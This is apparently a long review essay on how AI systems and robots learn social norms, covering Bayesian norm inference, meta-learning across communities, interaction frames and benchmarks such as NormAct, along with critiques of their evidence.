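Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the learner in a small grid world where agents gather apples. The apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". One newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed up to five norms, including a ban on taking apples from other agents' land and duties to clean the river and pay the cleaner.

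The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps. It did badly with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, giving it an average probability of only 0.4 at the end. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

A more serious problem was that the newcomer accepted too many norms:

| Norms in force | Share of them the newcomer learned | Share of the norms it accepted that were real |
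|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |

Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones. A duty to clean when the river is more than 30 per cent dirty also applies when it is more than 40 per cent dirty, but the learner updated each norm separately, so it didn't treat the second as redundant once it had evidence for the first. Other false norms were only regularities in the agents' behaviour. The agents cleaned the river so often that it rarely became very dirty, and newcomers concluded that nobody was allowed to move when it was more than 55 per cent dirty. This is like concluding that the café forbids ordering nine glasses of water because nobody does it.

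The model's definition of a norm makes this mistake easier. Formally, an agent believes in a norm when it believes that everyone will comply with a rule at least a certain proportion of the time, and a habit can meet that condition. A widely broken norm, like the one against cheating, would fail it. Comparing behaviour with self-interest helps to exclude habits, but only as far as the learner's model of other agents is right.

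### Norms across generations

In another experiment, each of six agents lived for a limited time and was then replaced by a newcomer that believed in no norms in particular. The ban on eating apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when they lived for 600. All the agents followed the ban, so a newcomer could learn it from five others. Each obligation applied to a single role, and the newcomer had only one other agent in that role to watch. The agents also resampled which norms to obey every ten steps, so they often gave up on an obligation halfway, which left the next generation even less to learn from.

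Groups of three agents that started without norms also converged on shared ones, even without punishment. Each agent tried out norms it was unsure of, and the others took its behaviour as evidence. Many of the resulting norms were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. A learner's false belief could become a real rule once everyone held it. Over-learning is therefore more worrying in a group of such machines than in a single newcomer, because the group could burden itself with rules that nobody wanted.

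When the experienced agents followed all five norms, they collected more reward and fewer apple fields dried up. The cleaning duties accounted for most of the improvement.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast these 300 steps with the millions they say agents need to learn norms through model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of how the world works. They cite the agents that learn from public sanctions and an earlier experiment with a similar berry game, reported in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* by Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020).

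A difference in speed this large is probably real, but the comparison isn't a fair test of the two ways of learning, because they were tested on different games. The model-free agents had to discover how their world worked and create a convention from nothing. The Bayesian newcomer started with a model of its world and a list of candidate rules that included the right ones, and it could see everything the experts did. It also needed far more computation for each decision.

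The experiments contained no sanctions, although the list of candidate norms included a duty to punish violators. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to obey it. They wanted to study only how agents learn what the norms are, so they gave their agents a motive to comply. But where people have no reason to break a rule, as in the example of the draughty corner, leaving out sanctions also deprives the learner of its best evidence that the rule exists.

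### Learning rules from what people say

People often state their norms. Olson and Forbus built a system that stores how common an act is separately from whether the group requires it, and fills in both entries from simple English sentences. It records that stealing is impermissible from the sentence "You should not steal" and that stealing sometimes happens from "people sometimes steal", and each sentence changes only one entry.

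The system handles disagreement by giving each statement a weight of 0.9 and leaving 0.1 uncommitted. In one example, a bus driver says that passengers may eat on the bus, and a sign says the same. Two friends say not to, and a stranger says that one *should* eat on the bus. The resulting belief is about 0.47 that eating is optional, 0.47 that it is impermissible and 0.04 that it is obligatory. Hardly any belief is left uncommitted, so the system represents the matter as disputed rather than unknown.

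Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that expressed a norm or a frequency and 135 that didn't, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognised all of the first group and wrongly found a norm in four of the second. It also answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. These are good results for reading, but the researchers had written or simplified many of the sentences, and the questions covered only what those sentences contained. The system couldn't yet learn from a mother shaking her head at a child who yells in a shop. It also didn't have to discover that what is normal differs from what is required, because its designers had given it a separate place for each.

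### A robot that learns who owns what

A robot can learn several things from a single correction. Suppose a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it mustn't pick the mug up, and that the first fact is the reason for the second. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that uses all three.

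The system records which actions people have allowed or forbidden on particular objects, and the probability that each person owns each object. From these it forms general rules, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which stops it from throwing away anything that belongs to someone. When a person forbids an action, the system starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything and adds conditions until the rule covers few of the objects on which the action is allowed. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the system narrows the rule. People can also give it rules directly.

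The system can also use rules to infer ownership. If it knows only the rule against throwing away owned things, and someone stops it from throwing away a block, it infers that the block has an owner. But the correction might instead mean that there is another rule. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to weigh the two explanations, so they used a cut-off. If more than 10 per cent of the corrections conflict with the current rules, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about ownership.

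They tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks, three possible owners and three rules to learn. When the system knew who owned what and received permissions for every block, its rules classified 99.5 per cent of actions correctly. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 78.7 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for a system that assumed everything was allowed. In a task of throwing away every permitted block, the learning system made about 6 mistakes, whereas the system that learned nothing would have made 15.

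With few examples, the learned rules often predicted the right permissions but had different conditions from the real ones. This is a practical case of the plus-and-quus problem, since many rules fit five blocks. Here a person can fix it just by stating the right rule.

The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, which refused a man's request to throw away a block because it had classed the block as somebody else's. The robot had learned the rule about other people's property, but when the man claimed to own the block, it accepted his claim without question and threw the block away. The system could learn rules only for its own actions, and it could not learn rules that depended on time, such as rules about borrowing.

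### Who supplies the possible rules?

In the experiments with apples and blocks, the designers chose the terms in which the machines could state a rule. The apple-gatherers could not have learned to let others finish speaking, however long they watched, because their language had no words for speech. As Köster and colleagues point out in their berry paper, a Bayesian learner that starts by giving a possibility zero probability can never come to believe in it. A longer list of terms makes such gaps less likely, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. *Language and Experience* (2025) counts more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules for simple games with only five objects.

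Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggested that language models could help, and later work makes this look feasible. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, use a language model to propose a few hypotheses, each written as both an English description and a short program. Their system favours short descriptions, runs the programs to see which match the evidence, and weights the hypotheses accordingly. When new evidence arrives, the language model revises the set.

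In one test, the system had to infer 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, which people had also tried to learn. Considering five proposals at a time, it matched people's accuracy across the rules far more closely than an earlier program that searched through 500,000. The system can also choose the question whose answer would be most informative. A newcomer to a café with this ability might ask whether a seat is free instead of sitting down to find out whether anyone objects.

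A learner that keeps only a few hypotheses may hold on to one after the evidence favours another. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to think of "numbers around 30", and many stick with it after 24, 21, 36 and 39 have made multiples of three more likely. The system of Piriyakulkij and colleagues does the same, which makes it a good model of people but perhaps not ideal for learning the norms of a new place. If its first afternoon at a café was unusual, it might be slow to give up what it learned there.

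None of these tests involved social norms, where the evidence is usually less clear. A language model may also be best at proposing norms that people write about. *NormGym* (2026) points out that existing tests of social competence use recognisable conventions, and instead uses arbitrary norms that an agent must learn by observing a community.

A proposed rule may also describe a routine that nobody requires. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write programs that would explain what someone has done so far, such as "wait for the green light, then go". They weight the programs by Bayes' rule and use the best ones to predict the person's next action. In a grid world, this predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. But a program for putting on a coat and joining the queue doesn't distinguish the habit from the norm. The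 method is fast largely because it doesn't work out people's goals, which a learner needs to know to tell when compliance is informative.

### Norms that are hard to state

Any learner that needs exact rules will have trouble with the implicit norm about how close to stand in a conversation. But programs can capture some procedures that people follow without fully spelling them out. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) had 58 pairs of people repeatedly choose spaces in a virtual car park. Partners received a heavy penalty if they chose the same space and a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour. A language model turned each pair's messages and early choices into programs. The best program for each pair scored an average of 0.66 for matching their later choices, compared with 0.56 for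 programs that trained people wrote for some of the pairs and 0.045 for random choice.

These procedures were easier to recover than most implicit norms, because the pairs had discussed them in writing. They were also joint plans, which people had good reason to follow even if no one would have blamed them for deviating.

A second experiment by Yu and Thompson, with 1,348 people, shows that such rules can also change as they spread. When people who had learned different procedures had to work together without talking, they often fell back on simpler versions. One procedure had the two players take turns at the cheaper space, but its simplified version gave that space to the same player every time. A learner that favours short rules could similarly leave out the part that made a practice fair.

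Another reply is that a learner can keep several possible rules and give each a weight, instead of settling on one exact rule. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) does this with hypotheses written in ordinary language, and the Bayesian agent in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) keeps 25 rules in free-form English at once. In another invented example, a learner might think it 20 per cent likely that people should stand at least 50 centimetres apart, 50 per cent likely that the minimum is 80 centimetres and 30 per cent likely that it is a metre. It would then be 80 per cent sure that 70 centimetres is too close, and could step back without knowing the exact limit.

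That works well as a guide to action, but it treats a vague norm as an exact one that the learner hasn't yet discovered. With enough evidence, the learner would become nearly certain of a single distance, though the group may have no exact limit.

It may be better to keep the rule in words, such as "don't stand uncomfortably close", and use a language model to judge each case. Piriyakulkij and colleagues do something similar for a shopping assistant, whose customers have preferences that programs can't easily express. But then most of the machine's information about the norm is in the language model's weights, as it is in the theory of pattern completion. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accept that habits may be the best way to represent some practices and rituals, but defend explicit rules for others because people can combine, explain and argue about rules.

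Even with a perfect list of candidate rules, a learner would need some estimate of how plausible each one is before it has seen anything. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents initially assumed that a ban on moving while facing east was just as likely as a ban on taking apples from someone else's land. Anyone who had lived in a few different places would find the first much less likely, and a machine might acquire similar expectations by learning the norms of many communities.

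## The view that machines should learn how to learn norms

Designers could try to prepare a machine for unfamiliar communities by training it in one community after another, each with its own norms, and scoring it on how well it adapts to the next. Memorising one community's rules wouldn't help in the next, so the machine would have to learn how to work out a community's rules from what it sees there.

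No single established method teaches machines how to learn norms. The proposal combines the theory of meta-learning with older research on how agents recognise different kinds of encounter. Most of the experiments closest to it had other aims.

### Training across many communities

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the theory for any family of tasks. Applied to norms, θ stands for the norms of one community and τ for the record of what a newcomer happens to see there. Training looks for the strategy π with the lowest expected loss:

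E[ℓ] = Σ_θ P(θ) [ Σ_τ P(τ | θ) ℓ(π; τ) ]

Here P(θ) is how often communities with norms θ appear in training, P(τ | θ) is the probability that such a community produces the record τ, and ℓ is the loss on that record. Summing over θ requires the learner to do well in many communities, and summing over τ requires it to do well on whatever record it sees in each, even one in which the only person to jump a queue goes unpunished.

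Training of this kind has two loops, as Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain. In the inner loop, a network with a memory spends some time in one community. Its weights stay fixed, so it can adapt only by changing what is in its memory. In the outer loop, the weights change so that the inner loop will go better next time. For a network that predicts events, the procedure is:

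1. Draw a community at random and clear the network's memory.
2. Have the network predict the next event from its memory and the last thing it saw. Then show it what happened, and add to its loss the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that event. Repeat until the visit ends.
3. After a batch of such visits, adjust the weights to reduce the total loss, and start again with new communities.

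The network is never given the norms that were in force. It can reduce its loss only by using the observations so far, which pushes it towards Bayesian inference.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose half the cafés in training object to phone calls. In those cafés a call draws a glare 80 per cent of the time, and in the others 10 per cent. On arrival, the network's best prediction is a 45 per cent chance of a glare. If the first call draws a glare, the café is probably one that objects, so the chance that a second call draws one rises to 72 per cent. If the first call draws no reaction, the chance falls to 23 per cent. A network that remembers the first call and minimises its loss will settle on these numbers, which are the ones Bayes' rule gives, without being told that there are two kinds of café.

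In general, the best prediction of the next event *x*ₜ, given everything seen before it, is

π*(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₍<ₜ₎) P(xₜ | θ, x₍<ₜ₎)

This is the average of the predictions under each possible set of norms, weighted by how probable that set is given the evidence. The trained network approximates this average without calculating any of its terms.

Ortega and colleagues tested the idea on coins of unknown bias. The best predictor needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should leave it in the same state. They trained a small network on sequences of ten tosses, and a plot of its memory states closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) extended the test to several prediction and gambling tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Their trained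 agents behaved like ideal Bayesian agents, and the two kinds were similar enough internally that each could approximately simulate the other.

These results depend on training finding the best strategy. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees this, though in practice training often comes close. Ortega and colleagues also assume that the true community belongs to the family of communities the network trained on.

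### What the method saves and what it costs

A designer who uses Bayes' rule directly has to list the possible norms and say how probable each one is. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave each of their 68 candidate norms a probability of 5 per cent. Binz and colleagues describe a similar guess in a model of how people learn mathematical functions. Its designers assumed that 98.8 per cent of functions are linear. The guess worked well, but nobody knows how often people encounter linear functions.

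Meta-learning needs only samples, so nobody has to write down the distribution they come from. Binz and colleagues imagine a biologist who has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres, and wants to predict the length of the next. If species average 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2, the best estimate is about 13.8 centimetres, slightly below the average of the three. A network could learn to make this correction by training on a large database of insect lengths. For norms, the equivalent would be a large collection of communities, with a record of what happens in each, which would be harder to assemble.

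A system that can predict glares may still behave badly. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train a system that acts. In one, an expert who knows θ supplies the right action at every step, and the network learns to guess what the expert would do. The network's own choices determine what happens next, so the record doesn't reveal what the expert knows. An ideal learner of this kind never treats its own actions as evidence about the community. Similarly, a newcomer who sits in the corner can learn whether people may sit there from how the others respond, but not from having sat there herself. In the other method, the network receives a reward and improves by trial and error. Applied to norms, the first method needs somebody who knows the proper behaviour in every training community, and the second needs a reward that reflects what each community requires.

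### Frames for encounters

Before a newcomer can apply what she knows about queues, she has to recognise that she is in one. That depends on learning the framework of the interaction, which consists of the roles, expected moves and permitted actions for that kind of encounter.

Rovatsos, Weiss and Wolf (2002), in *An Approach to the Analysis and Design of Multiagent Systems*, based a design for software agents on the sociological notion of a frame. In *Interaction is Meaning*, Rovatsos, Nickles and Weiss (2003) say that a frame contains the courses an encounter may take, the parties' roles and relationships, the contexts in which the encounter happens, and the parties' beliefs. An agent can also store its own experience in a frame, such as how well the encounter went last time.

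Suppose an agent walks into the café with a frame for table service. It compares the frame with the situation and finds a mismatch, because nobody has come to the table and people are standing in a line. It rejects the frame and searches its store for a better one. If it finds a frame for counter service, it tests that frame before acting on it. If no stored frame fits, it modifies the ones it has until one does. It then acts within the chosen frame and keeps checking whether the frame still fits.

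In the simplest version, the agent predicts what comes next by counting. Suppose it has asked "Is this seat free?" 20 times and got "yes" 15 times, "no" four times and a silent stare once. It then gives those responses probabilities of 75, 20 and 5 per cent. Rovatsos and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the outcome by its entropy, −Σ *P* log₂ *P*, which here is about 0.99 bits. If a barista has returned the agent's greeting 19 times out of 20, the entropy is about 0.29 bits, so the reply is much more predictable. But low entropy doesn't show that anyone would mind if the reply didn't come. A frame built from counts separates norms from habits only if the recorded sequences include what happens after someone breaks the pattern.

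*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Communicating Agents* (Rovatsos, Fischer and Weiss, 2004) describes a later version, in which an agent uses reinforcement learning to choose between frames. Each frame is a pattern of messages with blanks, together with a record of how earlier encounters filled the blanks, under what conditions and how often. Once the agent has chosen a frame, it picks the message with the best expected result and estimates the other party's reply from the most similar past encounters. It drops the frame if the conversation stops matching it or is no longer worth continuing. Rovatsos and colleagues recommend keeping to a frame for as long as possible, even if that means passing up a better move, because agents that follow established forms are easier to understand and rely on. They tested the method on simulated websites that negotiated over links to one another. In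 these tests, the designers supplied the patterns, and the agents learned when and how to use them.

Robotics has a related idea, the pragmatic frame, which goes back to the psychologist Jerome Bruner's studies of how children learn to talk. Vollmer, Wrede and colleagues (2016), in *Pragmatic Frames for Teaching and Learning in Human–Robot Interaction*, give Bruner's example of a mother reading a picture book with her son. She points and says "Look!", he looks, she asks what it is, he answers as best he can, and she responds to his answer and then says, "It's a pineapple." The sequence hardly changes from page to page. Only the word at the end is new, and Vollmer and colleagues call its place in the sequence the frame's slot. A child who knows the routine doesn't have to work out which of these sounds and gestures he is supposed to learn.

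Developers have mostly built frames into robots. Vollmer and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in which people taught robots words or actions. In one experiment they discuss, a person guided a robot's arm to teach it to feed a doll with a spoon. The developers had fixed the doll to the robot and set the system up to track the plate, and the experimenter signalled when the lesson began and ended, so the robot had to learn only the path of the arm. Vollmer and colleagues found that such work mostly lacked two features of human teaching, a large repertoire of frames and the ability to keep learning new ones.

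Norms could have a frame of this kind too. When someone breaks a rule, another person often objects and names the rule, and the offender gives way or argues. A newcomer who knows this routine recognises "the queue's over here" as a statement of what the café requires. The routine probably varies less between communities than the rules do, so it would be a good thing to learn from many communities. Neither line of research trained a system to do this. In both, people designed the procedure the agent uses to recognise a frame.

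### Systems that adapt to a new group

*Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (Ballou, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke, 2022) comes closest to the mathematical recipe. The researchers point out that a robot should keep further from people in a care home than in an office, and that training it from scratch in each place would take too long. Their system has an encoder, a network that turns a few observations of a new task into a short list of numbers, and a policy network whose behaviour depends on those numbers. The two networks train together on 100 tasks. The researchers then test the system on 20 new tasks, giving it 200 observations of each.

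In one of their simulations, a robot crosses a room where five people are walking. Its reward combines five terms: getting closer to its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping its distance, approaching unobtrusively and not moving fast in front of people. Each task gives the terms different random weights. The best version of the system earned an average reward of 344, and an ordinary learning algorithm trained on the same 200 observations earned 47 per cent less. The robot's behaviour also changed recognisably with the weights. When they favoured people's comfort, it steered around people even if that meant not reaching its goal. In another simulation, a robotic head chose where to look, and the ordinary algorithm needed about 50,000 steps to catch up with the system.

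The robot adapted quickly, but it had an advantage that no newcomer has, because its 200 observations included the reward after every step. Residents of a care home don't score each action. Ballou and colleagues suggest that operators could quickly try several reward functions in a new place and select a suitable one, but then the operators, not the robot, would be working out what the residents want. The encoder also used little of its capacity. In one version of the looking task, it used only one of its three numbers. Tasks that valued looking at people were at one end of that scale, tasks that valued looking at whoever was speaking were in the middle, and tasks that valued keeping still were at the other end.

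Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Social Contract AI*, removed the numbers and had a language model infer the group's policy from what its members did. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. The simulated users and the assistant all ran on GPT-4. The users followed a shared instruction, such as "be selfish when making offers", while the assistant started with a random policy. After each round, a separate copy of the model read the record of play and rewrote the assistant's policy. Its one fixed instruction was to find out the group's norms and fit in with them.

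When all users in a group followed the same policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one rewrite. Selfish users offered nothing and altruistic users offered everything, so the pattern was easy to spot. In groups where 80 per cent of users were selfish, the assistant became selfish in about 80 per cent of runs. Learning was slower when users' manners didn't match their offers, such as when generous users were rude. When an assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars had to divide grams of medicine, its offers depended heavily on the altruistic policy it had started with.

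The assistant learned a regularity. Users were instructed to be selfish, but nobody objected to a generous offer. Rejecting an offer could serve as a sanction, since it costs the proposer money, but Fränken and colleagues left the acceptances and rejections they recorded for a later paper. The assistant also did not learn how to learn, because it followed the researchers' written instructions for working out how a group behaves.

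In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by contrast, agents acquired the procedure itself through training. They learned by reinforcement, in a simulated world, to follow an expert player and learn from its behaviour. The expert sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agents had to remember what they had seen. Training also varied the tasks automatically and used an extra signal to direct the agents' attention to other players. The trained agents could learn from an expert in tasks not seen in training, with objects in new positions and different game structures. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of DeepMind research, adds that the agents could learn a new behaviour from a single human demonstration, despite having trained without human data.

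That is strong evidence that training across many tasks can produce a general ability to learn from others. But the agents were learning to find their way around, where following someone who knows the route is the right thing to do. An agent with this ability at the café would go to the end of the line if an expert customer did, and would probably also put on a coat if the customer did.

### Supplying the principles instead

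In the opposite approach, researchers study people, work out the principles themselves and give them to the machine. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, using a game in which one player controls a pedestrian, the other controls a car, and both want to cross a junction first. Players gain 50 points for crossing first, but lose points for changing speed and lose heavily if they collide.

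Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 games between people and compared those that went well with those that went badly. In the good games, it became clear early who would go first, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually went first. The researchers added these three principles to the prompts of five language models. Without the principles, three of the models ran a higher risk of collision than people did and were no more likely to cross first. With them, the same three ran a lower risk than people and crossed first about as often.

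The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to imitate one of them. In games against people, the program that followed the principles produced a combined score nearly four times as high as the version without them, and 43 per cent higher than two people achieved together. Other small programs were trained only on recordings of human games, and none did as well. Of these, the one trained only on the best games did worst. Yang and colleagues think this was because those games never showed anyone recovering from a bad start.

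They conclude that imitating trajectories can't recover the logic of human coordination, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They found the principles by comparing games in the same dataset, so the data contained the information needed to find them. The program with the principles also inherited whatever the language model had already learned about traffic. A learner trained across many different games might have found the principles too, but they didn't test one.

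Their principles also describe how two people avoid getting in each other's way, which is not quite what a group requires of its members. The penalty for a collision came from the rules of the game, and no player could reproach another for pushing ahead. Supplying the principles still worked well here, and they are easier to inspect than a network's weights, but someone has to repeat the research for every kind of encounter.

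### What the training communities have to contain

If designers train a learner across many communities, whether it learns norms or habits depends on how the two are correlated in training. In the earlier café example, customers either leave their empty cups on the table or carry them back. Suppose that in every training community the regulars frown at one of these acts and require the other. The learner could then follow one of two simple procedures, doing what most customers do or avoiding whatever draws frowns.

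| Most customers | The regulars frown at | Required act | Copying the majority | Reading the frowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cup | Carrying it back | Leave it | Right | Right |
| Carry it back | Leaving it | Carry it | Right | Right |
| Leave the cup | Leaving it | Carry it | Wrong | Right |
| Carry it back | Carrying it back | Leave it | Wrong | Right |

If training includes only communities like the first two, copying the majority and reading the frowns both score 100 per cent. Their loss is the same, so nothing in the outer loop favours reading frowns over copying. A learner could learn either procedure from a million such communities, and testing it on more of them would not reveal which. If all four kinds are equally common, copying scores 50 per cent and reading the frowns still scores 100. The outer loop then favours reading the frowns, because how common a behaviour is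 varies independently of whether it draws sanctions.

In the experiments in Skymeadow and in the berry game of Vinitsky and colleagues, what most agents did was usually also what they enforced.

A few exceptions in training may not be enough, because real frowns are sometimes mistakes. Suppose a frown is nine times as likely to fall on a forbidden act as on a permitted one, and that the majority does the forbidden thing in one training community in 100. When an ideal Bayesian learner sees somebody frown at what most people are doing, the odds that the act is forbidden rise from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8 per cent, so the learner goes on copying the majority. It would need three independent frowns to change its mind, which would raise the probability to 88 per cent. A learner trained on an equal mix would be 90 per cent sure after one. Both reason perfectly, but their training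 gave them different starting odds.

The equal mix has a drawback, because people mostly do what their group requires. If the majority is in the wrong in only one community in 100, a learner that trusts a single frown over the majority's behaviour will be mistaken 11 times out of 12. Varying the proportion during training as well might be better. A learner that could observe several practices in one place could then estimate how closely that community's habits match its norms.

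Training also needs to include habits that nobody enforces and give the learner a reason not to copy them. If everyone in a community wears a coat and the learner loses nothing by wearing one too, it can get a perfect score by copying every habit, so it will over-imitate. Training it in a warm café where everybody keeps their coats on would help, as long as the score penalises discomfort.

### Norms outside the family

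The learner is limited to the family of norms its designers chose. The robot that Ballou and colleagues trained to cross a room can adapt to any weighting of its five reward terms, but it can't learn to avoid walking between two people who are talking, because none of the terms depends on whether anyone is talking. A more varied set of communities would cover more norms, but not every possible one. Binz and colleagues cite a well-known result that no learning algorithm beats another when averaged over all possible problems. A learner that picks up norms quickly must therefore treat some kinds as more likely than others.

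An unfamiliar kind of norm could mislead such a learner. Suppose every community in training applied its rules to everyone, and the learner then visits a café where only regulars may use the window table. If it sees one person sit there without any reaction and another get a glare, it may conclude that the regulars are careless about enforcing the rule. Or if people in training always frowned at offenders but people in the new place become very polite, the learner may miss their disapproval. A trained network isn't limited to an explicit list of candidate norms, as some Bayesian learners are, so it might do better or worse than they would. Ortega and colleagues note that its accuracy on inputs it never saw in training depends on how well it generalises. Even a small change from training can be enough to cause an error, as the example of the assistant that had to divide medicine shows.

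The problem of plus and quus also arises at this level, since any finite set of training communities fits more than one procedure for reading a community. "Avoid what draws frowns" and "avoid what draws frowns, unless there are more than 20 people in the room" give the same results in training if no training community was that large. Designers can choose training communities that distinguish between the procedures they think of, as with copying and frowning, and can hold back some kinds of norm for testing, as *NormGym* does, but they can't rule out every alternative. This may matter less in practice than in philosophy, because networks learn some procedures more easily than others. But the easier procedure isn't necessarily the right one, and copying the majority is easier than working out who frowned at whom and why.

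Language models may already have gone through something like this training. Their training text comes from a huge number of communities, and a model predicting the next line of a forum discussion does better if it can tell what that forum tolerates. This would help explain why language models can adapt to a new setting from a few examples in a prompt. However, nobody designed the mixture, and it probably contains far more about some communities than others. That might be one reason the models Eriksson and colleagues tested underestimated the differences between societies.

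### People also learn how to learn

Defenders of the view can reply that people are in the same position. *Social Meta-Learning*, by the developmental psychologists Allen and Ilgaz (2017), argues that children aren't born knowing how to learn from others and have to learn whom to imitate, what to imitate and when. At around four, for instance, they start to give more weight to whether a person has been right before than to how familiar the person is.

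The most striking evidence is over-imitation. If an adult taps the top of a box before opening it, young children will often tap it too, even when they can see that the tapping does nothing. Children of three and over do this more than younger ones, and adults copy such steps even more faithfully than children. This is odd if the aim is only to open the box, since older children understand boxes better. Allen and Ilgaz explain it by comparison with billiards. Someone who wanted only to get the balls into the pockets would use his hands, but he wouldn't be playing billiards. They think children have learned from experience that what an adult does with an object is often part of a shared practice, whether or not it has any physical effect. Allen and Ilgaz interpret their own experiment with children in the same way.

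If they are right, human norm learning also depends on expectations from earlier communities, and those expectations sometimes lead people to copy things that no norm requires. In that case, the fact that a machine's expectations came from training can't be a decisive objection to it. A traveller who has only known places where people complain openly may also miss a polite rebuke.

The comparison doesn't show that a machine's training communities resemble the ones a child grows up in. The machine and the child also differ in when they stop improving as learners. A child who picks up a billiard ball is soon corrected, and the correction can change how she watches the next game as well as how she plays this one. In the standard recipe, the outer loop ends before deployment, so the machine can learn a new café's rules but can't get better at learning rules. Designers could let the outer loop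 continue, but a machine that spent years in a place where people punished each other unjustly might then interpret the next community the way it had learned to interpret that one, as people sometimes do.

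## What counts as evidence of sensitivity to norms

A machine that joins the queue at a café may have learned that customers require one another to queue, or only that most of them do. To find out which, researchers need a situation in which the two kinds of learner would act differently, and many tests of social knowledge don't include one.

### Asking what a system already knows

The simplest tests use questions about familiar norms. *NormGym* describes three datasets of this kind, illustrated here with invented examples. Social Chemistry pairs everyday situations with rules of thumb that people wrote, so it might pair "playing music on a night bus" with "it's rude to disturb other passengers". NormBank organises norms by social and cultural setting, and an entry might record that shouting is acceptable in a stadium but not in a library. Social IQa contains multiple-choice questions about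 ordinary interactions. One might be about what Sam will do after spilling coffee on a stranger, with apologising, dancing and ordering cake as the possible answers.

A model can correctly choose to apologise for a spilled drink by drawing on the many descriptions of such accidents in its training text, even if it could never work out the rules of an unfamiliar place. The correct answer also doesn't show whether the model has learned a norm or only a habit, because most people would apologise and others would expect them to. The same doubts apply to the models that predicted how appropriate Americans find various behaviours.

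A system may also know a norm and fail to use it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 550 simulated scenes, each shown from the agent's point of view. The agent had an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road. It could use a crosswalk or cut straight across, and the instructions didn't mention crosswalks. Other scenes involved waiting in a queue, returning shared objects and staying out of private rooms. The researchers scored the agent's planned actions and ignored its explanations.

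GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene. When the instructions contained nothing about norms, the models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. A broad reminder, such as "traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. In the scenes with used dishes, the models reached the goal 64.7 per cent of the time but never washed up unless prompted.

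The researchers also tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro. Five general norms retrieved from NormBank raised its compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent. A written description of the relevant objects and people, with no rule in it, raised compliance to 67.1 per cent, almost as high as when the rule was stated. Gemini had apparently learned many of these norms already but failed to identify when a scene called for them. However, the description gave it a hint, because a person had chosen which details to include. Nobody separately checked whether the norms from NormBank were relevant. Some failures may also reflect how the models interpreted the task, since an assistant that does only what it was asked might leave the dishes alone.

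These failures are more informative than a success would be. Crosswalks and queues are familiar settings, so a planner could pass most of the scenes by doing whatever people usually do there.

### The facsimile argument

A model could also give the right answer for the wrong reasons. Haas and colleagues discussed this as the "facsimile problem" in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The argument distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations.

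UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, explains the argument with help from Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper. Models have probably seen the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, so researchers need new ones. The paper's example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Models can also be brittle. In one case, they gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. A competent model should also respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't. For example, people usually disapprove of lying to a spouse, but not if the lie is part of a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

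Researchers could test for norms in the same way, but they would first have to know the group. The day of the week doesn't affect whether a lie is wrong, but it does affect whether people may wear jeans at an office that allows them only on Fridays.

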